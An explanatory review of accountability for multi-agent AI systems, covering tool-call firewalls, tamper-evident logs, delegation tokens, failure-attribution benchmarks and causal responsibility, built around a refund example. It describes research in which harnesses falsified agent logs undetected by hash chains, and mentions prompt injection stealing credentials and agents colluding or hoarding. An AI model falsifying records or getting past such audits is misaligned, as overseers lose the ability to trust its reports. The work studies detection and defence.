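The evidence on enforcement comes from Aegis, a firewall that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run, checks each one against a policy and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks prepared for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Each record identifies the agent that made the call and the session, but includes only part of the delegation chain behind it.

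The same research group built the scanner, the firewall and the recovery method described below, and tested each separately. It has not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that polices patterns of behaviour as well as single actions. The system continuously logs how agents interact, traces responsibility through the network, and looks for harmful patterns that develop among them. It then intervenes, for example by penalising an agent, redistributing resources or adjusting the agents' goals. In simulations with up to 100 agents, these interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in more than 90% of the configurations tested.

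Continuous tracing could show the shop that its checker goes silent whenever the queue is long, which an audit of one payment would miss. However, Alqithami's 90% measures how often the interventions worked, and a system can stop hoarding without correctly identifying which agent started it. The log must also record any interventions. If the system changed an agent's goals at 21:00, an auditor examining a payment made at 22:14 needs to know which goals the agent had at that time.

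### Recovering authorship from the text

Sometimes only the team's final text survives, for instance because someone pasted it into an email. For such cases, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026, *When Only the Final Text Survives*) give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it generates. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the text, calculates which agent's key fits best at each point, and looks for places where the best-fitting key changes.

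With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. A statistical method that used no hidden signal attributed 73% to 77% correctly, so the signal helped, but most tokens could be attributed without it.

A second experiment tested whether the agent that caused a task to fail could be identified. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, the keyed method identified the right agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. Without the keys, accuracy was at most 4.2%, and with keys and intact transcripts it was 33% to 54%. These figures are not comparable with the 82% to 87%, which is the accuracy for identifying who wrote a passage rather than who caused a failure.

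The method works only if the agents cooperate and someone registers their keys in advance, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal. It would also not help with the checker, because the checker produced no text to attribute.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Most proposals for protecting logs use hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before:

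`h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)`

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a simple version, which would work like this for the refund log:

1. The software hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting value.
2. Each later entry stores the previous hash, and the software computes a new hash from both.
3. Suppose someone later changes the 22:13 entry from "no verdict" to "approved". The entry no longer matches its own hash. If the forger recomputes that hash, it no longer matches the one stored in the 22:14 entry.
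4. A verifier recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

A forger with full access to a hash-chained log can rewrite an entry and recompute every later hash, so the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a hash saved elsewhere, where the forger could not change it. The saved hash would also reveal that someone had deleted the newest entries, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

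Digital signatures also make log entries harder to forge. Only someone with the private key can sign a valid entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger who holds the private key can still produce valid entries, so in the IETF draft AGTP-LOG (2026), the platform that operates the log signs them, and the agents they concern never have the key.

### What a valid chain cannot show

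Hashes and signatures protect an entry once the software has written it, but they do not show that the entry was true or that nothing went unrecorded.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages to the model, calls tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's log and made the harness falsify the log in 28 runs. The chain verified in every run, although the harness had left out the model's reply in half of them and added a sentence the model had never written in the other half.

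Records can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sent three, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, this or a similar problem left gaps in 19 records that all looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and showed the originals and the altered copies to separate readers. A panel of people recognised 37% of the altered copies. One language model recognised 49%, and another recognised 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals as altered.

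A second record, written by something the harness does not control, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model, the programs the agent ran and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own log, counting events missing from the log as omissions and log entries with no match in the second record as fabrications or rewrites. In their strictest test, with all rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 untouched records.

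They also tried a harness that falsely reported, both to the model and in the log, that a failed software test had passed. The message traffic then contained the false result too. The ledger still exposed it in all 11 runs where a test failed, because it contained the exit code that the test program had returned to the operating system.

These were single coding agents working for at most seven minutes, so the numbers may not hold for a team. But the refund team already has a second record, the bank's list of payments, and a gateway could supply another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between agents and their tools, and between agents, and logs every call with a shared identifier. If the checker's verdict had passed through such a gateway, a copy would exist even if the orchestrator had lost the original. If the verdict were missing from both logs,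 the auditor could conclude with much more confidence that the checker had never sent one. Neither log would show that the purchase date was false, because both would accurately record what the database returned.

### Which agent acted, and on whose authority

If all six agents log in to the bank with the same password, the bank's records will show only that the shop made a payment. An auditor can't identify the agent from its behaviour either, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time (*AI Identity*, 2026).

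*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The language model must not have access to the credentials, because a malicious message could trick it into revealing them.

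The auditor also needs to know whom the agent acted for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which an agent logs in as the user and outside services can't tell the two apart, from delegation, in which the agent presents a token that names both the user and the agent.

A delegation chain needs one token for each handover. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a token that includes the sender, the recipient, the permitted actions, an expiry time, a signature and a hash of the previous token. The first sender must be a human, and each later sender must be the recipient of the previous token. For example, the head of customer service could authorise the orchestrator to grant refunds of up to 1,000 dollars until midnight, and the orchestrator could authorise the paying agent to pay one customer 900 dollars. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes some token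 formats that let any holder narrow the permission but never widen it, so the paying agent could not raise its own limit. In *AIP* (2026), each handover adds only 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and the system accounted for 0.086% of the total delay in a test with a real team.

A valid chain of tokens would show that the paying agent had permission to pay, but not who caused the mistake, because the eligibility agents' wrong reports influenced the payment without passing on any authority.

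Agents often ask the user to confirm an action in a chat window, but Kasselman and colleagues write that this does not in itself count as authorisation. A separate authorisation server must issue a grant for the action. Zhao describes an invented law-office agent that emails a document to an outside address after a user clicks to confirm. The mail system logs the delivery, but the authorisation server has no matching grant, so the email breaks the firm's policy. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the only evidence of approval comes from the software under audit. Even a proper grant would not show whether the user understood the document's contents.

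### Draft standards for logs

To use entries from several programs together, an auditor must be able to match them. Tracing tools allow this by attaching a common identifier to every step of a task. A survey of 17 such tools, which Nian and colleagues discuss, may by its own account have missed links between steps. An audit architecture in a 2026 IETF draft would instead pass information along with the task, so that the records connect the user's intent, each delegation, the authorisation and the action.

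Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal tampering and contain at least seven kinds of information:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and whether the system authorised it
- the time and an identifier for matching entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission, and its cause

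Zhao objects that recording "the requested action" does not require recording its details. The shop's log could meet this minimum with "pay" but not "900 dollars", and an auditor could not then tell whether the rule for refunds above 500 dollars applied.

Several other drafts compete. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. The IETF draft on "Proof-of-Behavior" adds signed receipts meant to show that a policy check took place before the action. Another IETF draft (2026) specifies a format for recording agents' conversations. None of these is a finished standard, and an Internet-Draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further, since an IETF working group has adopted it under a new name. Outside the IETF, an international standard for AI logging,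 ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026.

### Privacy, cost and handovers between companies

A log detailed enough to explain every refund also contains customers' names, purchases and complaints. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such records can conflict with privacy laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but they do not resolve the conflict.

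One option is to record less. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields the audit's rule needs. For the approval rule, these would include the amount, the approver and the times, but not the customer's name. Another option is to erase data later without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* stores the sensitive content of each entry in encrypted form and computes the hashes from fingerprints of that content. After the retention period, it wipes the content but keeps the fingerprints and decisions, so the chain can still be verified. Years later, the shop could still prove that its team had approved or refused a refund, but it could no longer find out that the purchase date had been false.

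Computing time is unlikely to be the main burden, given the delays measured for Aegis and *AIP*. Storage is more noticeable. The outside ledger of Dai and colleagues needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because some harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step. Someone also has to write a short set of rules for each log format before a program can compare the ledger with the log.

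Decisions are hardest to reconstruct when one company's agent hands work to another's. If the paying agent belongs to a bank, the shop has the messages about eligibility and approval, while the bank has the record of what its agent did with them. Both may be reluctant to share their full records. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record.

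Opinions differ on how much new technology this requires. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by a co-author of the identity draft, argues that the necessary standards already exist and that the field has an "assembly gap". *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers it an unsolved problem to make delegation records that keep their meaning as they pass between models, tools and services. The first view is more convincing for permissions than for audits. The identity draft explains how an agent can exchange its token for one that another company's server accepts, so the shop's authority could reach the bank's agent. But it leaves the rules and the criteria for compliance to each company. Before the first payment, the shop and the bank would still have to agree on a shared transaction number, which fields each will log, how long they will keep them, and who may see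 them after a dispute.

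## How accurately can a failure be traced to one agent and one step?

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs of 184 failed runs, some of which had 130 steps, to find out what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected these logs for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* to find out whether a language model could do this work instead. They call the task failure attribution, which means using the log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure.

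### The earliest decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define the cause by imagining a correction. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. Earlier steps stay as they were, and later steps change to fit the correction. If a trace contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts:

`(i*, t*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t such that Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ') = 0`

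Here τ is the trace, τ' is the same trace with agent i's action at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

The night of the 900-dollar refund gives a short trace to try this on:

1. The orchestrator sends the request to the two eligibility agents.
2. The first eligibility agent compares the false purchase date with the policy and reports "eligible".
3. The second eligibility agent does the same.
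4. Another agent computes the amount, 900 dollars.
5. The orchestrator forwards the case and the amount to the checker.
6. The deadline passes without a verdict from the checker.
7. The paying agent pays.

Steps 2 and 3 produced wrong reports. If the orchestrator goes ahead when either eligibility agent reports "eligible", correcting only one of these steps would not have stopped the refund, because the other would still have let it through. But if the checker had replied in time and noticed the false date, the paying agent would have received a refusal, so step 6 is a decisive error. Step 7 is also a decisive error, because the paying agent could have waited for an approval. Step 6 comes earlier, so the failure is traced to the checker.

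But if the checker could consult only the same database, it would have approved the refund and the shop would have lost the money anyway, so step 7 would be the only decisive error.

Small differences in the definition also change which agent counts as the cause. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, correcting a step also makes the later actions correct. Taken literally, correcting step 2 would repair step 3 too, so the first eligibility agent would be the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step, which makes the checker the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, the failure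 is attributed to the verifier. In the refund trace, failure became inevitable only when the money left, so the paying agent is the cause under this rule.

The checker's silence also fits these definitions poorly, because they assume that agents take turns, one per step. A silent agent does not act, so step 6 is in the trace only because the shop's software logged the missed deadline. Without that entry, a tool that has to pick one step could not pick the silence.

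### The first benchmark

The 184 traces form a benchmark called Who&When. Of these, 126 come from teams each assembled by a program for a single question, and they average nine steps. The other 58 average 29 steps and come from Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents, including one that browses the web and one that reads files. The questions require research and tools. A typical question from one of the source collections asks for gyms within five miles of a museum in West Virginia.

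Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the traces in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, and repeats this until one step is left.

The best scores were 53.5% for finding the agent, from judging all at once, and 14.2% for finding the step, from judging step by step. The abstract presents both as results of one method. Both are averages over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the question. On the same average, judging all at once found the step 8.7% of the time, which is worse than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge with the whole trace has more evidence about which agent went wrong but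 struggles to find the exact place in a long text. In the longest traces, no method found the step more than a few percent of the time.

Using one method to find the agent and then another to search only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as judging the whole trace at once. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the strong reasoning models of the time, did not consistently beat GPT-4o. Later work has improved on all these figures.

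### Following an error through the log

In one Who&When trace, the team violated a requirement about a five-minute walk. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, use it to show why reading a log from top to bottom is not enough. The violation surfaced at step 19, but it could have come from the orchestrator at step 14 or from the web-browsing agent at step 16. Their system, CHIEF, published in February 2026, first turns the log into a graph:

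1. A language model splits the run into subtasks and extracts what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
2. It links the subtasks, agents and steps that depended on one another.
3. For each subtask, it writes down what success would have required. It then works backwards from the end to find subtasks that fell short, and looks for suspect agents and steps inside them.
4. For each suspect, it checks whether the error began there or came from an earlier step. It drops errors that the team later corrected.

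CHIEF also has a rule for agents that get stuck in a loop. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same command despite repeated errors, and to the agent carrying out the commands if that agent keeps failing while the planner tries new approaches.

With the correct answer available, CHIEF found the step in 52.0% of the short traces and 29.3% of the Magentic-One traces. On the longer traces, it used about two and a half times as many tokens as judging all at once. With the graph but without the backward search and the final check, its accuracy on the short traces was 24.6%.

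Liao and colleagues published a related system, EMFA, in October 2026. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back the information that led there. A language model then goes through the traced steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. EMFA searches separately for unproductive loops, because agents can repeat themselves without passing on wrong information. The two searches produce at most four suspects, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on the short traces fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

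In the refund case, a graph of information flow would connect the payment to the eligibility reports and the false date, but not to the checker, which produced no information for anyone to use. EMFA partly addresses this gap with simple checks for required actions that agents omitted.

### Fuller traces and reruns

Who&When records what agents wrote but omits some of what they were given, such as their full prompts. Chen and colleagues judge that these omissions make it impossible to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of its cases. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with the inputs to every step, the tool logs and a working copy of each system.

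Their best method without reruns is an agent that searches the trace and looks up details as needed. It named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When it could see only outputs, as in Who&When, the figures were 54% and 17%. Inputs help show which agent made the mistake. If an orchestrator forwards a refund case without the amount, the checker's refusal to decide will look like the checker's mistake unless the trace also shows what the checker received.

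With access to a working system, an auditor can also test a suspicion by changing the suspect step and rerunning the team from there. This raised step accuracy to 33.3% and agent accuracy to 66.7% when the judge was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the accuracies were 27.6% and 60.6%.

Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, when the orchestrator was planning and handing out work, but the method was least accurate there. It found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of these runs, compared with 52% in the last third. A bad plan may not cause visible trouble until much later.

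FAMAS, an earlier method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, reruns the whole failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. When given the correct answer to the task, it found the step responsible for the failure in 41.4% of the Magentic-One traces, well ahead of CHIEF. It used about 430,000 tokens per trace, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF, and did much worse on the short traces.

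### Small trained detectors and probes

A judge does not have to be a large language model. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, published in June, use a small language model only to convert each step into a list of numbers. A much smaller network then scores every step:

`score_t = l_t + β·Δ_t + γ·b_t, where b_t = −(t − 1)/(T − 1)`

Here l_t is the network's estimate, and Δ_t measures how abruptly the run changes around step t. The last term falls from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last, so it favours earlier steps when the other terms are nearly equal. StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short trace, versus 2.92 for the fastest language-model judge. It found the step responsible for the failure in 29.6% of the short traces and 23.0% of the Magentic-One traces.

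StepFinder was trained on several thousand artificial failures generated for the same kinds of team. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, show how much the choice of training data matters. They trained StepFinder and their own small detector, ASCon, on a different collection of traces. The two detectors found the step responsible in 52.7% and 63.3% of new traces from that collection, but in only 19.0% and 20.1% of Who&When traces without retraining. A company that buys such a detector would have to retrain it on its own failures or expect a similar drop. ASCon was more useful when its scores were given to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when it received ASCon's scores along with the trace.

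In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues used small open models as judges and recorded their activations at the end of each step. They then trained probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to pick out the failing step from those activations. On the short traces, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen found the failing step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the same model answering the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

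They then tried to close the gap by intervening in the model. They took the signal from components whose attention tends to settle on the failing step and fed it into components that determine the number the model writes as its answer. Qwen's accuracy rose to 30.2%, which makes it more plausible that the model already contained some of the information. But only the probes were trained on labelled failures, so part of their advantage over the prompted models may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where mistakes usually occur.

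### The scores side by side

All results in this table are for Who&When. "Long" means the Magentic-One traces and "short" means the traces from automatically assembled teams. Each cell gives the percentage of failures traced to the correct agent, then the percentage traced to the correct step.

| Method | Model | Judge sees correct answer? | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | no | 12.0 / 4.2 | 29.1 / 19.1 |
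| All at once, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | no | 53.4 / 3.5 | 51.1 / 13.5 |
| Step by step, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | no | 32.8 / 8.8 | 26.0 / 15.3 |
| FAMAS, in Wang and colleagues | not stated | yes | 62.1 / 41.4 | 55.6 / 23.8 |
| CHIEF, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 77.6 / 29.3 | 76.8 / 52.0 |
| CHIEF, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 72.4 / 29.3 | 68.8 / 45.6 |
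| StepFinder, Zhu and colleagues | small trained network | no | – / 23.0 | – / 29.6 |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | no | 74.1 / 32.8 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Prompt only, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | not stated | 67.9 / 35.7 | 65.1 / 52.4 |
| Prompt only, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | not stated | 78.6 / 39.3 | 61.9 / 46.0 |
| Prompt only, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | not stated | 82.1 / 35.7 | 66.7 / 50.8 |

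The best scores for finding the step are therefore about 52% on short traces and about 40% on long ones, and the best for naming the agent are 77% and 82%. Much of the progress in finding the step comes from newer models. On the short traces, GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain prompt finds the step about as often as CHIEF does when given the correct answer, although CHIEF names the right agent more often. None of these studies gave the strongest models of 2026 both a full trace and a way to rerun the team, so higher scores may already be possible.

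Small differences in the table mean little because the test sets are small. Judging by the percentages, the three newest models were tested on only 28 long and 63 short traces. On the long ones, Opus 4.8 identified the correct step in one more trace than Opus 5. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the full set of long traces is only two traces.

### How reliable are the labels?

A score of 50% means that the tool agreed with the human label half the time. This is only as informative as the label.

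In Who&When, one of three experts labeled each trace, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The three discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and then each reviewed another's work. This process gave each trace a single label, but a different group of experts might have chosen another. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion. Agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

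In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement when they let people answer freely. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 traces. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about how the team of agents should have worked. One analyst might expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code, so they find the first mistake in different places.

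These figures probably exaggerate the problem for Who&When, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and did not have to look for the earliest decisive one. Still, the figures support the objection by In and colleagues that a benchmark that accepts only one answer counts some reasonable answers as wrong.

In and colleagues propose that a judge should rank the suspect steps. The ranking scores higher if the steps that most experts marked come first, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long traces and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, caused the poor results. That seems right for some of the short traces, but 0.44 on long traces is still weak.

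Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times. In the refund trace, the orchestrator acts at steps 1 and 5. If it had left out the amount at step 5, a judge that picked step 1 would get full marks for agent accuracy but send the shop to inspect the wrong message. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long traces but the right step in only ten, so it made this error in 13.

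### Corrections that nobody carried out

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but most of these methods never make the correction. The experts who labelled Who&When predicted its effect instead, as do the judges in CHIEF and EMFA. A high score therefore shows that a tool's predictions largely match the experts', but not that the correction would have worked.

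Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step and rerunning the team also changes later prompts, tool results and the way the agents coordinate, so reruns may point to different causes. Their system, AgentLocate, uses a judge that reasons about the correction without carrying it out. Several other models then review the judge's answer, with their votes weighted by their stated confidence. Their feedback is also used to train the judge.

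Chance also complicates this, because language models can behave differently on identical inputs. If the shop made the checker reply at step 6 and the refund then came out right, the team might also have got it right on a second try without the correction. The shop would need to rerun the task many times with the correction and many times without it, then compare the failure rates. This would estimate how much the correction changes the probability of failure, whereas the benchmark's definition is based only on whether a run succeeds or fails.

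A failure may have no single decisive error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for one root cause and may not work when a series of small deviations adds up to a failure. If both eligibility agents' reports are wrong, either one is enough to let a refund through, and nobody checks the case afterwards, correcting either report alone would not stop the refund.

### Good enough for debugging

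A developer repairing a team of agents can tolerate many wrong answers. When tuned for top-three accuracy, StepFinder included the labelled step among its top three candidates in up to 65% of short traces and 35% of long ones. Reading three steps is much quicker than reading a whole trace, and a developer who finds nothing wrong with them has lost only a few minutes. A developer who finds a plausible fix can test it on many tasks to see whether failures become rarer, regardless of which step an annotator would have labelled.

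Combining several opinions also helps. Asking models from different companies gave In and colleagues better rankings than asking one model several times. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak early methods could agree with the experts about which agent in Magentic-One caused the most failures. A shop with hundreds of failed refunds could learn this way that the checker deserves attention first, even if many individual attributions were wrong.

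When a tool assigns blame for a single refund, its errors do not average out. The best tools still pick the wrong step in about half of short traces and more than half of long ones. Some also have built-in preferences unrelated to fault. StepFinder favours early steps, and EMFA has rules for choosing between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. A developer may find these preferences useful as shortcuts, but whoever has to answer for the payment could reasonably object to them.

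Even a perfect tool would not account for the agents' duties. If the shop had used only one eligibility agent, correcting its report would have saved the 900 dollars, so that report would have been the earliest decisive error. But the agent had compared the dates as its duty required. The checker and the paying agent were both in breach of the commitments in the log. A tool that must return one agent and one step has to leave out at least one of them and cannot show how responsibility might be divided between them.

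## How should responsibility be divided when several agents contributed?

Lawyers often use the but-for test to identify causes. Under this test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The shop would not have paid the 900-dollar refund if the paying agent had waited for approval, so the agent's conduct was a cause.

The but-for test fails when something else would have brought about the same outcome. If the team had no checker and one "eligible" report was enough for payment, correcting either of two wrong reports alone would not have stopped the refund, so by this test neither report caused it.

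A backup that is never used causes a similar problem. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, so by the but-for test Suzy did not break the bottle. Similarly, the paying agent in the refund team might pay without waiting for a verdict, and the checker might wrongly approve the refund a minute later. The money would have gone out even if the paying agent had waited.

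### A better definition of cause

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles both cases. An act can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it in a situation where certain other facts were different. If the second eligibility agent had reported "not eligible", the payment would have depended entirely on the first agent's report, so that report is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second agent's.

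This alone would make the late approval a cause too, since the payment would have depended on it if the paying agent had waited. The definition therefore also requires that the act still produce the outcome when the steps in between keep their actual values. In reality, the approval never triggered a payment. If an auditor holds that fact fixed and imagines the paying agent waiting, no payment happens, so the approval is not a cause.

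Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the definition in symbols. X = x is the act, φ is the outcome, M is a model containing an equation for each variable, and u is the background situation. The act is a cause of the outcome if:

`AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and φ`

`AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x', W ← w'] not φ`

`AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w', Z' ← z*] φ, for every subset Z' of Z`

`AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC2`

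The sign ⊨ means "makes it true that", and an arrow means setting a variable by hand. AC1 requires that both the act and the outcome happened. W contains the facts that the auditor may change, and Z contains the rest. AC2(a) requires some setting of W under which changing the act prevents the outcome. AC2(b) is the safeguard, and z* stands for the real values of Z. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, such as Suzy sneezing while she throws.

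Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because an auditor may hold other facts at their real values but may not change them. The two wrong eligibility reports then form one joint cause, and each report is part of it. One reason for the change is that the older version can count people as causes of an outcome they opposed. In an election where candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none, it counts B's voters as causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's voters had switched to C, a single B voter could have produced a tie by switching to C too. Under the stricter version, B's voters are not causes.

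Some cases remain unclear, including, as Halpern admits, his example of two companies polluting a river. One dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and the other dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older version, the smaller polluter may also be a cause, depending on whether the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms.

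### How close did each agent come to making the difference?

Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a number between 0 and 1, the degree of responsibility:

`degree = 1/(k + 1)`

A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the party's conduct. If the conduct is not a cause, the degree is 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

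In the team without a checker, one other report has to change before either eligibility agent's report matters, so each agent gets a responsibility of 1/2. When two mistakes are both necessary, each agent gets 1. Suppose a customer is owed 90 dollars, but one agent computes 900 and a checker fails to veto the payment. Either a correct amount or a veto would have prevented the overpayment. The approval that arrived after the payment gets 0.

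On the actual night, the checker and the paying agent each have a degree of responsibility of 1, assuming that the checker would have noticed the false date. Each eligibility agent has a degree of 1/2. The degrees add up to 3, which is possible because they are not shares of a total.

Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that degrees of responsibility match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But they don't reflect some differences people care about. For example, the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both get a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

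The result also depends on how the auditor models the events. If the orchestrator acted on whichever eligibility report arrived first, the later report is like Billy's rock, and its responsibility is 0 instead of 1/2. The log therefore has to record which report triggered the payment. In the late-approval case, the paying agent's responsibility is 1 if the auditor is allowed to imagine the agent waiting, receiving the approval and still not paying. If the auditor rules out that situation as unrealistic, the agent's responsibility is 1/2.

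### Splitting the 900 dollars

If the shop wants to divide its loss among the agents' suppliers, it needs shares that add up to 900 dollars. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, provides them. Imagine correcting the agents one at a time in a random order. The agent whose correction finally prevents the payment takes the whole loss for that order, and its share is the average over all orders:

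`share_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]`

Here n is the number of agents, S is any group that does not include agent i, and v(S) is 1 if correcting everyone in S would have prevented the payment and 0 otherwise.

| Case | But-for test | Degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong eligibility reports, either enough for payment | neither is a cause | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
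| Wrong amount and missing veto, both necessary | both are causes | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Approval that arrived after payment | not a cause | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row shows a weakness of this calculation. Correcting only the paying agent would not have saved the money, because the approval would have released it a minute later. The calculation therefore splits the loss between the paying agent and an approval that had no effect. An auditor should first remove acts that were not causes and then divide the loss among the others. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) also excludes such acts before calculating degrees of responsibility, and stresses that these degrees are not shares.

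On the actual night, the checker and the paying agent each get 5/12 of the loss, or 375 dollars. The eligibility agents each get 1/12, or 75 dollars, because correcting one of them helps only if the other is the only agent already corrected.

Shares are suitable for dividing a bill but not for judging how serious an agent's failure was. If ten agents could each have stopped a payment and none did, each has a share of 1/10 but a degree of 1. Judging by shares would make each failure seem less serious as more agents were added. Degrees are also more useful for deciding what to repair. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 is critical by itself.

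But degrees of responsibility can hide differences within a team. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that degrees let us compare different models, while Shapley-style values compare the players within one model. In its example, players 1 and 3 together are responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. If no other pair and no single player is responsible, the Shapley value gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

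### What the agents knew and what prevention would have cost

None of these numbers depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

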